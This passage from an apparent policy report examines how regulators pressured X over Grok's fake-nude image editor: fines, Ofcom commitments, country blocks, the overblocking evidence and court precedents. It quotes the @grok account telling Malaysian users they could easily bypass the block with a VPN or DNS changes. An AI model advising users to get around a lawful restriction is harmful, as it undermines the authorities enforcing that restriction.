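X nevertheless paid the fine, and the Commission confirmed the payment in March, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). A company that appeals must either pay in the meantime or provide a financial guarantee. X also proposed changes to its checkmarks, then a plan for the archive and researchers' access. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, judged that plan insufficient in June, mainly because of weak auditing. The European Commission's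 *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the Commission accepted it anyway on 16 July, after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

So X has formally complied while denying wrongdoing. But the changes are not due until January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened the investigation. If a Grok case took as long, it would end in 2029.

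TikTok faced similar complaints about its own advertising archive and negotiated. The Commission made TikTok's promises binding on the day it fined X, and gave TikTok up to 12 months to fulfil them. The two companies' deadlines fall within about six weeks of each other, and TikTok paid no fine. The comparison is rough because X had more breaches to fix, but fighting the Commission seems to have gained X very little extra time to fix its archive. X may still benefit if the court narrows the Commission's powers.

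### X's commitments to Ofcom

X has been more willing to bargain in Britain. On 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted a set of public commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content:

- X will review reports of such content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will consult outside experts about its reporting systems, after some organisations said they could not tell whether X had received their reports.
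- It will withhold accounts in the UK if users report them for illegal terrorist content and X finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

The targets cover only reports that users make through X's dedicated UK tool, and they allow longer delays than they seem to. X could review 85% of reports in six hours, leave the rest waiting more than five days on average, and still meet both targets. The targets also measure only how fast X reviews a post, not whether it makes the right decision or keeps the post from coming back.

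The first quarterly report showed that weakness. X met its targets, and Ofcom saw signs of improvement but planned to check the figures with its own tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, Ofcom doubted that X's removal tools worked well, because the same material seemed to reappear. Ofcom also heard mixed accounts of whether X had kept working with experts.

In October, Cheshire presented X to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee as an early success, saying that the company "has changed" and that Ofcom wants new behaviour, not just fines. The claim is fair with regard to review times. Ofcom obtained measurable targets within five months of starting its programme on hate and terrorist content, while its Grok investigation has lasted almost eleven months without a decision.

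But the commitments do not settle whether X broke the law before May or whether these targets are enough to comply with it. They also set no precedent for other platforms. They are not backed by a binding decision of the kind that Article 71 of the DSA allows, so Ofcom probably could not fine X just for missing a target. It would first have to prove that X breached its underlying duties.

X has also changed Grok during Ofcom's separate investigation of it, and now stops people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography through the Grok app. Punto Informatico notes that anyone can get around this block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. The same bargaining could produce limits on the image editor. But Ofcom should ask for a maximum failure rate as well as a fast response to complaints, because other people may have seen a fake nude by the time someone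 complains about it.

### Collecting from a company abroad

Securing payment was the easier part of enforcing the EU fine, because XIUC has its base in Ireland, where national courts can enforce the Commission's fines. Fines are much harder to collect from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the regulator's country. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information request. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. American courts have traditionally declined to collect other governments' fines.

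Small foreign companies sometimes comply. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information, and the provider introduced the checks.

Under Dutch law, the companies would owe any penalties to Offlimits, not the state. Once a Dutch court had fixed the final amount, Offlimits could collect the penalties from XIUC in Ireland under EU rules. Collecting from xAI in the United States would be slower and less certain.

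Brazil tried a more aggressive method in 2024, during a dispute over accounts that X had refused to remove. A Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, and had about 18 million reais taken from X and Starlink to cover X's fines. Musk controlled both companies, but SpaceX did not own X at the time, so its other shareholders helped pay fines for a decision they had no part in. SpaceX now owns X, which makes the method less unfair, but a court would still need a legal reason to charge one subsidiary for another's debts.

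Large companies can also slow a case by contesting each step. X, Meta and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation, and X said complying would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). Cheshire said the three companies had brought 50 lawyers to face Ofcom's two.

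### Should managers be personally liable?

A manager may fear prosecution more than a fine that the company pays. Under the Online Safety Act, a senior manager named in a company's response to an information request can be prosecuted if the company fails to comply with the request. Managers can also be liable if, through their consent or neglect, the company disobeys a final Ofcom decision on child sexual abuse material. The most serious offences carry up to two years in prison.

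French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in August 2024. The following month, Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The arrest probably contributed, though Telegram did not say so. Musk, by contrast, ignored a French legal summons in April 2026, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. A prosecutor has limited means of compelling a billionaire who stays in the United States.

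The danger of personal liability is that authorities target whoever is easiest to reach. When Moraes threatened to arrest X's legal representative in Brazil, X closed its office there. A local lawyer cannot retrain Grok or switch off the editor. Personal liability is easier to defend when it falls on someone who could have fixed the fault and chose not to, and the British rule about named managers comes fairly close to meeting that standard.

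### App stores, payment firms and advertisers

Other businesses can pressure X faster than a court can. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its app store in November 2018 after child abuse material appeared on Tumblr, which banned nearly all adult content within about a month. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, and within days the site took down millions of videos from unverified users.

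Both services complied quickly, but Tumblr also removed a lot of lawful art and writing. Neither its users nor Pornhub's performers had a hearing first. A payment firm loses little by cutting off too much, so it has little reason to be precise. British courts can order such firms to withdraw from a service, which at least means a judge decides.

US lawmakers asked Apple and Google in January to remove both Grok and X from their app stores. Removing only Grok would have been much narrower, but would have left the versions inside X available. An app store could also require X to disable the editor to stay in the store, which would come closest to a feature-level order. Payment firms have less influence over Grok, because Offlimits could still make illegal images with a free account in March.

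Advertisers have left X before, most visibly in 2023. X then sued a group of them for organising a boycott, and the industry body it accused of coordinating them closed within days, saying the case had drained its resources. Companies can still decide individually to stop advertising on X, but they now have reason to avoid acting together.

SpaceX has warned investors about these pressures. Its prospectus, quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, mentions "user or advertiser backlash" and limits on selling through certain partners. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the inquiries could shut it out of some markets. Companies have to disclose such risks whether or not they expect them to happen. A firmer sign of the pressure is that SpaceX set aside more than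 $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is more than three times the EU fine.

### Threats to withdraw

A platform can also put pressure on a government by threatening to leave. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law requiring it to pay publishers, and mistakenly took down the pages of health and emergency services. It restored news after the government agreed to amend the law. Canada passed a similar law in 2023 without making the changes Meta wanted, and Meta has kept news off Facebook and Instagram there since that August. WhatsApp and Signal said in 2023 that they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. The British government kept the disputed power in the Online Safety Act but said it would not use that power until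 the technology was feasible, and both apps stayed.

These companies objected to rules about something central to their service or their costs. A ban on fake nudes threatens X much less. Musk denied a 2023 report that he was considering pulling X out of Europe over the DSA. If X left over this ban, it would lose its European advertising revenue to keep one narrow function.

If xAI threatened to withdraw Grok's image editor from Europe, it would be offering what a regulator might have ordered anyway. Only a threat to withdraw X itself has force, because millions of people would lose their posts and contacts over a dispute about Grok. A narrow order is the best protection against that threat. If the regulator orders a change to one function and X shuts down its whole service in Europe, users can see that the shutdown was X's choice.

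### Objections from Washington

The American government has responded to European enforcement with trade threats and entry bans. On 16 December 2025, eleven days after the fine, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming several, including Spotify and SAP. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Another was Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its estimate of Grok's images a month later. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

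In January, when British ministers would not rule out a ban on X, the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna threatened legislation to impose sanctions on Britain. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that on 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the General Court case over the fine. The department argued that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description fits X poorly, because X has an Irish company and tens of millions of users in the EU.

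The Commission still opened the Grok case a month after the visa bans and defended its fine, though the retaliation may have made officials more cautious. The Grok case has moved slowly, but DSA cases were also slow before Washington retaliated, so the delay alone does not show that the pressure worked. The effect on individuals is clearer, because a researcher who depends on an American visa now has a reason not to study X.

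### Is this censorship?

*X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), by ADF International, a conservative legal group that supports X's appeal, calls the DSA "an online censorship law". The argument deserves serious attention, because a platform that could lose 6% of its turnover for leaving up too much, and far less for taking down too much, will tend to remove lawful posts. This can happen without officials ordering any particular deletion, which makes it hard to challenge in court. Americans may lose posts too if a company applies its European rules everywhere.

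The Commission replies that it is enforcing laws that elected bodies passed, with evidence that a court can review. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU has a "sovereign right" to make such laws. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) adds that complying is "not optional but obligatory". These answers show that the Commission acts under the law, but a lawful rule can still suppress too much speech.

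The content of each measure better shows how far it restricts speech. The December fine concerned misleading checkmarks and withheld information. It did not require X to delete anybody's opinions, and the remedy gives the public more information. An order against fake nudes does restrict expression, but it does not limit what people can say about the woman in the photograph.

The criticism applies best to Britain's hate-speech commitments, which attracted much less American anger. Deciding whether a post is illegal hate speech takes judgment, and moderators who must work quickly will sometimes remove lawful posts. The published targets measure speed but set no limit on wrongful removals. Ofcom could answer much of the objection by requiring X to report how many posts it restores on appeal.

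## What network blocks can and cannot single out

When a company refuses to change a feature, a government can order internet providers to block it, which they can do without the company's help. But providers see much less of what people do on a service than the company does, and they can block only what they can see.

### What a provider can see

Suppose a woman in Jakarta opens X on her phone and taps the Grok tab. Her phone does four things, usually in under a second:

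1. It looks up the name x.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and gets back a numerical IP address. Her internet provider usually runs the server that answers.
2. It sends data to that address. The provider has to read the address to deliver the data.
3. It sets up an encrypted connection. Its first message normally includes the server name, x.com, in readable form, because many websites can share one address.
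4. Through the encrypted connection, it requests a particular page or function, such as x.com/i/grok, and sends her photograph and instruction.

The provider can interfere with the first three steps but cannot read the fourth. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* that the full web address (URL) of an encrypted request travels inside the encrypted channel. A filter must therefore rely on what is visible outside the channel or break the encryption.

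| Type of block | How it works | Smallest target | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNS | The provider returns no address, or the address of a warning page | A server name, such as grok.com | Users can choose another DNS server |
| IP address | The provider drops all traffic to the address | Everything at that address | Unrelated sites go down, and the target can move |
| Server name | The provider cuts connections that show the name | A server name | Newer encryption can hide the name |
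| Full URL | The provider decrypts traffic and reads the request | A page or function | It exposes everyone's private traffic |
| App store | Apple or Google withdraws an app in one country | A whole app | Installed copies and the website keep working |

A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the DNS, IP and server-name blocks, because the provider then sees only a connection to the VPN company.

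Providers could once block individual pages. In December 2008, several British providers blocked a single Wikipedia article because the Internet Watch Foundation had classed the album cover on it as a potentially illegal image of a child. People could still read the rest of Wikipedia, although the filtering disrupted editing. Wikipedia has since encrypted all its pages, so a provider could now block that article only by blocking the whole English edition.

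A government could regain this precision by making people install a certificate that lets providers decrypt their traffic. Kazakhstan tried it in 2019, and Apple, Google and Mozilla made their browsers reject the certificate. Blocking an image editor does not justify this level of access, because anyone who can read a request to Grok this way can also read bank passwords and private messages.

An internet provider can block grok.com and leave x.com accessible because the domain names differ, but it generally can't block Grok inside x.com without blocking X. Blocking the @grok account is even harder because users' requests and the account's replies are ordinary posts on X. The user's phone never contacts a separate Grok service, so the provider has no separate connection to block.

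Network blocks can single out one function in some cases. If X's app fetched Grok's answers from a separate server name, a provider could block that name alone, at least until X moved the function back to x.com. A provider can also sometimes recognise a function by the pattern of its traffic. In August 2025 Russia restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram but left their text messages working. A call is fairly easy to recognise because it sends a steady stream of small packets in both directions. Editing a photograph involves an upload followed by a download, as does posting one and then scrolling, so a filter that looked for this pattern would probably interrupt a lot of ordinary use.

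App store removals are no more precise than network blocks. Apple can remove the Grok app from its Indonesian store and keep X, but it can't take Grok out of the X app. Removal also leaves existing copies on people's devices. When Apple and Google dropped TikTok from their American stores in January 2025, people who already had the app could still use it for most of the weeks it was absent from the stores.

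X sees every request and can turn off Grok for one country while keeping the rest of the platform running. A network block can therefore stop a bundled feature mainly by pressuring the company to turn it off.

### Three blocks in January 2026

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all tried to block Grok without blocking X. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, under a 2020 regulation that requires platforms to keep prohibited content off their systems, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesia officially blocks Grok as AI deepfake scrutiny intensifies across markets* (2026). Indonesia's communications ministry also summoned X to explain itself.

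Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. X's replies, on 7 and 9 January, dealt mainly with how users could report images. The regulator concluded that this did not address risks in Grok's design, and it ordered a restriction on Grok on 11 January. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction applied only to Grok, not to the whole of X (Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026)).

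| Country | Block began | Access returned | Basis for restoring access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February | A letter from X Corp. setting out planned safeguards |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | xAI's pledge and a technical assessment |

The Philippine block affected grok.com, but Grok was still available on X. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reports that customers of the provider Globe who tried to open grok.com got a security warning, with a certificate from a Globe page called "forbiddenaccess". Globe was apparently redirecting them to its own page, and their browsers detected that it wasn't grok.com. Some people using X's mobile app also saw a "Connection Issue" notice when they tried the chatbot. A block on a separate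 server name could have caused this, but so could an ordinary fault.

The @grok account also kept posting during the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, and anyone in either country who opened X could still see its posts. It wrote "Sorry for the inconvenience" about Indonesia's block, according to China Daily's *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Asked about Malaysia's block, it replied that users could easily bypass it with a VPN or different DNS settings, though a chatbot is a poor source on how providers are blocking it.

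Malaysia may have intended a broader restriction. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) describes the suspension as covering Grok "on X and xAI". Malaysian internet providers could block xAI's website, but only X could have switched off Grok inside its platform.

The blocks closed one important route, the standalone Grok app, which China Daily notes still made pictures for free even after X began charging for image generation. Someone in Kuala Lumpur who wanted a fake nude now needed a VPN or a paid X account. That probably deterred casual users more than determined ones. But the blocks left Grok available on X, where its pictures were most public.

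### Did the blocks work as pressure?

The blocks failed if they were meant to stop people in these countries from using Grok. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary for a Singapore research institute, instead presents them as conditional measures that the governments would lift once the companies complied with local law and added stronger safeguards. On this view, leaving X available was sensible because the governments could pressure the companies without silencing X's users.

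The order of events in Malaysia somewhat supports this view. Before the block, X answered a demand for safeguards by describing its reporting tools. Ten days after the block began, X's representatives met the ministry and the regulator, and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) records that X confirmed it had put the required measures in place. Indonesia kept its block the longest, and on 27 January its minister was still waiting for proof of compliance (Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026)). X Corp. then promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, restrict some features and tighten its internal policies, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

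But other governments were pressing X at the same time. Its worldwide restrictions of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, while British ministers were openly discussing a ban on X. Nobody can tell from the dates how much each contributed. The Philippine block is the weakest evidence that blocks influenced X, because it began two days after X announced those restrictions.

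The promises were also hard to check. Malaysia restored access based on X's explanations and what the Malaysian regulator called "initial confirmation". In the Philippines, xAI said that Grok would no longer allow "any content manipulation", according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026). Taken literally, that would have ended all image editing there. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that several agencies carried out a technical assessment first, but the whole block lasted only five days. The Reuters tests don't show what Grok did for users in Manila, but they are a good reason to test such a pledge before accepting it.

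The blocks probably sped up negotiations, and they gave each government a specific promise to enforce. All three said they would keep monitoring Grok, and Indonesia threatened to block it again. The threat was credible, since Indonesia had blocked more than 2.7 million pieces of online content in 2025, mostly for gambling. Trajano argues that this kind of experience helped the three governments act quickly, but warns that bans by individual countries may push abuse towards less regulated services.

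The blocks also restricted little speech, because few people rely on grok.com to talk to their families or follow the news. Blocking X would have restricted much more, so these cases provide little evidence about whether doing so would be justified.

### Unrelated sites at the same address

Blocking grok.com by name need not affect other websites, but blocking by IP address often does. Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites, looked up 255 million domain names for *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022). About 16 million IP addresses served all of them, and 100 addresses were enough to reach almost half of the names.

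Cloudflare has a commercial interest in opposing IP blocks. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) is more reassuring, and describes the collateral damage from security block lists as minimal. Almost half of the addresses on those lists hosted only one domain. The findings are compatible, since Cloudflare also found a single name at about 44% of addresses. Many addresses host one site but a few host enormous numbers, so the damage depends mainly on whether a block list includes one of the crowded addresses.

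In August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 of Cloudflare's IP addresses to stop 14 websites that copyright holders wanted blocked. Cloudflare says this made thousands of other sites unreachable for two days. A year later, the Austrian telecoms regulator ruled that one of these IP blocks had broken EU net neutrality rules. TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023) reports that the regulator allowed only DNS blocks from then on, because they were generally enough to protect copyright holders.

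In 2013, Australia's financial regulator asked internet providers to block fraudulent investment sites by IP address. One request also blocked about 1,200 other sites, including the Melbourne Free University's. The regulator then reviewed its earlier requests and found that one had affected about 250,000 domains. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that the staff responsible hadn't known that several websites could share an IP address.

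The regulator also said that fewer than 1,000 of those 250,000 domains had any substantive content, though that is still a lot of websites to block by accident. Many domain names lead to empty pages, advertisements or nothing at all, so a count of blocked domains can greatly overstate what the public loses.

#### Italy's Piracy Shield

Since February 2024, copyright holders in Italy have used an automated platform called Piracy Shield to report the IP addresses and domain names of illegal football streams, which internet providers must block within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check a request first. Within a month of the launch, a block on one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

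The regulator doesn't publish its block list, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a copy leaked online in *90th Minute*. They checked it against two websites that show whether a given address or name is on the list, then searched internet records for other sites at the same addresses. By June 2025, Italy had blocked 10,918 IP addresses, nearly all of which were still on the list.

These blocks wholly or partly affected 7,114 domain names that nobody had reported for piracy. Of these, 1,931 returned a web page, and the researchers inspected each one:

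- 510 had nothing to do with streaming;
- 617 were streaming sites;
- 804 were impossible to classify, for example because the page was empty.

The 510 blocked sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. All but two were blocked by IP address, and only 131 addresses were involved. The count is conservative because the researchers couldn't see every domain and included only sites they could confirm by eye. A critic of the scheme might quote the much larger figure of 7,114.

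The length of these blocks is harder to defend, because domains that Piracy Shield affected by accident stayed affected for an average of about 320 days, while a football match lasts two hours. Pirates often rent an IP address briefly, and the next user may never learn why Italian customers can't reach it. A Portuguese hosting company lost email contact with its Italian customers this way and asked for a new address without knowing that Italy had blocked the old one.

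Blocking by name can also cut off legitimate services. In October 2024 a copyright holder reported a Google server name for blocking, and Italians lost Google Drive, which relies on that server name, for several hours. A DNS block affects everything that depends on the name, which is little for a pirate site but a great deal for a name like x.com.

#### Spain's match-day blocks

Spain's blocks are shorter but affect far more sites. Since February 2025, internet providers there have blocked IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LaLiga, the top football division, under a Barcelona court order. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that collects tests from volunteers' devices, measured the effect between January and June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*.

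OONI mainly looked for addresses that failed in more than 90% of tests from a Spanish network within an hour, but in fewer than 1% of tests from Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million domains to see which used those addresses. The blocks affected 554,507 of them at some point, or about 6%. During many matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains at once. About 90% of the affected domains were on Cloudflare's main network, and a single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592.

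The count includes some of the pirate sites themselves, and unlike Sommese and colleagues, OONI did not inspect every page. OONI began its domain lookups in May, so for earlier months it had to assume that the domains had not moved. But volunteers tested only some addresses, so OONI probably missed some blocks. The affected sites included Amnesty International branches, UNICEF sites and the Australian Senate.

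The blocks generally began shortly before kick-off and ended soon after the match, which is much better than leaving a car mechanic on a blocklist for most of a year. But OONI recorded 144 separate hours in which Telefónica, one of Spain's largest providers, blocked more than 400,000 domains. Telefónica also broadcasts LaLiga matches, so it has a commercial interest in strict blocking.

LaLiga blames Cloudflare, accusing it of "knowingly protecting criminal organisations for profit", according to Xataka On's *Spanish Soccer League Ordered ISPs to Block Access to Cloudflare*. The complaint has some force, since putting pirate streams and lawful sites behind the same addresses makes the streams harder to block. But blocking those addresses takes the lawful sites offline, and their owners usually have no say over who shares their address.

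#### Russia and Telegram

Russia's attempt to block Telegram in 2018 disrupted many other services but left Telegram available to most of its users. A court ordered the block in April, after Telegram refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic to servers rented from Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator blocked whole ranges of those companies' addresses, about 18 million at the peak. Online shops, the messaging app Viber and some Google services stopped working for many Russians. Russia dropped the ban in June 2020.

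Observers got the figure of 18 million from copies of the list that the regulator sent to providers. They were counting addresses, not websites, and many cloud addresses are unused, so the figure doesn't show how many services failed. A better measure of the damage comes from the previous year. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit whose work Cloudflare cites, found that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million online resources by June 2017, and that 97% of them were not the intended targets.

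Russia has since installed equipment that inspects traffic inside providers' networks, which makes its blocks more selective. In 2025, the equipment let Russia restrict calls without cutting off messages. Other governments could buy similar equipment, but it would also help them monitor what their citizens do online.

### What gets past a block

Underblocking often starts with the providers. The EU banned several Russian state media outlets in 2022, and each provider had to implement the ban. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) tested DNS blocking from volunteers' connections across Europe over about a year. Providers differed widely, and they blocked the outlets on the first sanctions list more often than those added later. In Slovenia, the tests found frequent blocking of the first group and no blocking of the later ones. Some German providers overblocked by continuing to block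 two sites after the regulator had taken them off its list.

Blocked sites can also move to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues had address records for 6,630 of the domain names that Italy blocked, and 4,039 of them later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the blocklist. Websites change addresses for ordinary reasons too, so not all 4,039 were necessarily evading the block. Piracy Shield may still have reduced illegal viewing, as TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) reports, because many viewers will not follow a stream from one address to the next.

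Such gains may not last. Barnes and colleagues cite research that found blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no lasting effect on the number of people downloading illegally. Users learned to get around the block, and new sites appeared. The effects of legal action against file sharing typically faded within about six months.

Authorities can extend the block to the tools people use to avoid it. Italy now requires VPN and DNS companies to apply its blocklist, and in February 2026 LaLiga reportedly won orders against two VPN companies. Each extension makes evasion a little harder but also involves more businesses that did nothing wrong and may have no presence in the country.

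### How much lawful use a block costs

These cases use the word "overblocking" for different quantities. Two rates make them easier to compare:

- **Overblocking rate** = lawful use lost ÷ all lawful use
- **Underblocking rate** = targeted use that continues ⁠÷ all targeted use

Russia's 97% is the share of blocked resources that were not targets, so it shows how imprecise the block was but not how much of the internet Russians lost. Spain's 6% is closer to an overblocking rate, but it counts domains instead of visits and includes some targets.

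To illustrate the rates for a platform, suppose people in one country use Tern, the imaginary messaging app with the Retouch image editor, a million times a day. Each message, call or edit counts as one use. Retouch edits make up 1% of uses, or 10,000 a day, and half of those edits produce prohibited images. That makes 5,000 prohibited uses a day and 995,000 lawful ones.

If the government blocks Tern and nobody gets around the block, all 995,000 lawful uses stop. The overblocking rate is 100%, and 99% of the blocked activity did not involve Retouch.

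| Measure | Lawful uses lost per day | Overblocking rate | Underblocking rate | Lawful uses lost per prohibited image stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block Tern, with no evasion | 995,000 | 100% | 0% | 199 |
| Block Tern, with some VPN use | 895,500 | 90% | 40% | about 299 |
| Turn off Retouch everywhere | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 1 |
| Filter Retouch's edits | 250 | 0.025% | 5% | about 0.05 |

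The second row assumes that a VPN preserves 10% of lawful use but 40% of the abuse, because people determined to make fake nudes have more reason to install one than people sending ordinary messages. If that is right, VPN use means that the block stops less of the abuse and prevents more lawful use for each image it stops. The last row assumes a filter that refuses 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly refuses 5% of lawful edits.

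If a function makes up a share *f* of a platform's activity, and a share *q* of that function's use is unlawful, blocking the whole platform stops (1 − *fq*) ÷ *fq* lawful uses for each unlawful one. With *f* at 1% and *q* at 50%, that is 199 lawful uses. If *q* is only 1%, it is 9,999.

These figures overstate the loss in one way, because many people would send the same message through another app. They also give equal weight to a thumbs-up and a call to a hospital, and a fake nude may do more harm than the loss of thousands of casual messages. The ratio isn't enough to determine whether a block is justified, but it shows how much lost communication the harm has to outweigh.

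### Nepal's ban on 26 platforms

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered providers to block 26 services whose owners had not registered with the authorities, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and Signal. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed available.

More than two million Nepalis work abroad, and many of their families relied on the blocked apps to talk to them. Small businesses lost the pages where they took orders. Demand for VPNs rose sharply as people got around the block, but those who didn't know how to use one were still cut off.

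On 8 September young protesters marched in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament and other public buildings. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The ban was only one cause of all this. Protesters were already angry about corruption and had spent weeks sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Many of them saw the ban as an attempt to silence that criticism, and the killings then turned a protest into an uprising. Blocking only X over fake nudes, in a country with less political tension, would probably not provoke anything similar. But people may not believe a government's stated reason for a block, especially if they are using the platform to criticise that government.

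Nepalis also went back to these services to deal with the crisis. Within days, activists were using Discord, one of the 26, to debate who should lead an interim government. Thousands took part, and their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, became prime minister. Counting blocked domains or lost messages would not measure the value of that discussion.

### How far the piracy evidence applies

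Most of the measurements come from blocks on pirate sites. A pirate streaming site contains little except pirate streams, so a block that hits only that site blocks almost no lawful speech. The main risk is to other sites at the same IP address, and a DNS block usually avoids it. When the target is a platform such as X, most of the lawful speech at risk is on the platform itself. Even a DNS block that affected no other website would cut off all of X's users who had no way around it.

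An IP block on X could also cut off unrelated sites, much as Spain's blocks do, because X uses Cloudflare, where sites share IP addresses. A Cloudflare outage in November 2025 took down X along with many other services. In September 2024, X briefly came back in Brazil during a court-ordered block after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare. An authority that decides to block a platform should therefore block its domain name, not shared IP addresses.

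Evidence on how blocks of pirate sites are evaded applies only partly to social networks. VPNs work equally well for both, and internet providers are likely to apply a platform block as unevenly as they applied the EU's media sanctions. But a pirate site can reopen under a new name with the same films, while X would lose much of its value if it had to keep changing its name or if most of its users in a country couldn't follow. A block that some people evade can therefore still seriously damage a social network, because those people find fewer friends there.

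This also makes a block a stronger threat against X than against a pirate. Anonymous streamers have no local revenue to lose and no representatives to send to a meeting, while X had both in Malaysia, and its representatives attended. Piracy research hardly measures this pressure, so a government that wants to apply it has only a few cases to learn from, including the three Grok blocks.

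## When courts allow a whole service to be blocked

A government that blocks X to stop one function should expect X, its users or both to sue. The closest precedents concern insults to a dead president, folk tales about cannabis, pirated films and a riot. None involves an AI feature, but judges in very different legal systems have asked similar questions in these cases.

European cases mostly depend on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to give and receive information in 46 countries, including Britain. Any restriction must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", so courts apply the proportionality test. People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

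### Turkey blocks Google Sites and YouTube

In June 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on a website whose owner was being prosecuted for insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The site was hosted on Google Sites, a service for building web pages. The telecoms authority told the court it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed the next day. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to a site of academic writing that had nothing to do with Atatürk. It was still unavailable almost three years later, although the prosecution of the first site's owner had ended by then.

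In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that blocking Google Sites breached Article 10. Turkish law let judges block a publication that they suspected of an offence, but nobody suspected Google Sites or Yıldırım of one. The Turkish judges had also accepted, without checking, the telecoms authority's claim that no narrower block would work. The European Court did not rule out blocks that affect innocent sites, but it required "tight control over the scope of bans" and effective review by a judge.

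One of the judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wanted stricter rules and listed 11 things any blocking law should contain, including a time limit, notice to the people affected and a right of appeal. His separate opinion is not binding, but later judgments came close to his position.

The second Turkish case involved a service much more like X. Turkey blocked YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 because of ten videos. Three legal academics challenged the block, but the Turkish courts said the academics had no right to do so because they were not parties to the case. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because the three used YouTube actively in their work and had no equivalent service. It had rejected an earlier complaint from one of them, Yaman Akdeniz, about blocked music-streaming sites, partly because listeners could easily find music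 elsewhere. A cartoonist whose readers are all on X would therefore have a better claim than someone who occasionally looks at posts there.

Turkey lost both cases because no statute allowed it to block a whole site, so the Strasbourg court never decided whether ten illegal videos could justify blocking YouTube. Turkey had meanwhile changed its law in March 2015 to permit whole-site blocks where officials cannot block the specific content. The Turkish cases strongly support a challenge to a government that blocks X without a statute, but they are much weaker support if the government has passed a statute allowing the block.

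### Russia blocks the innocent along with the guilty

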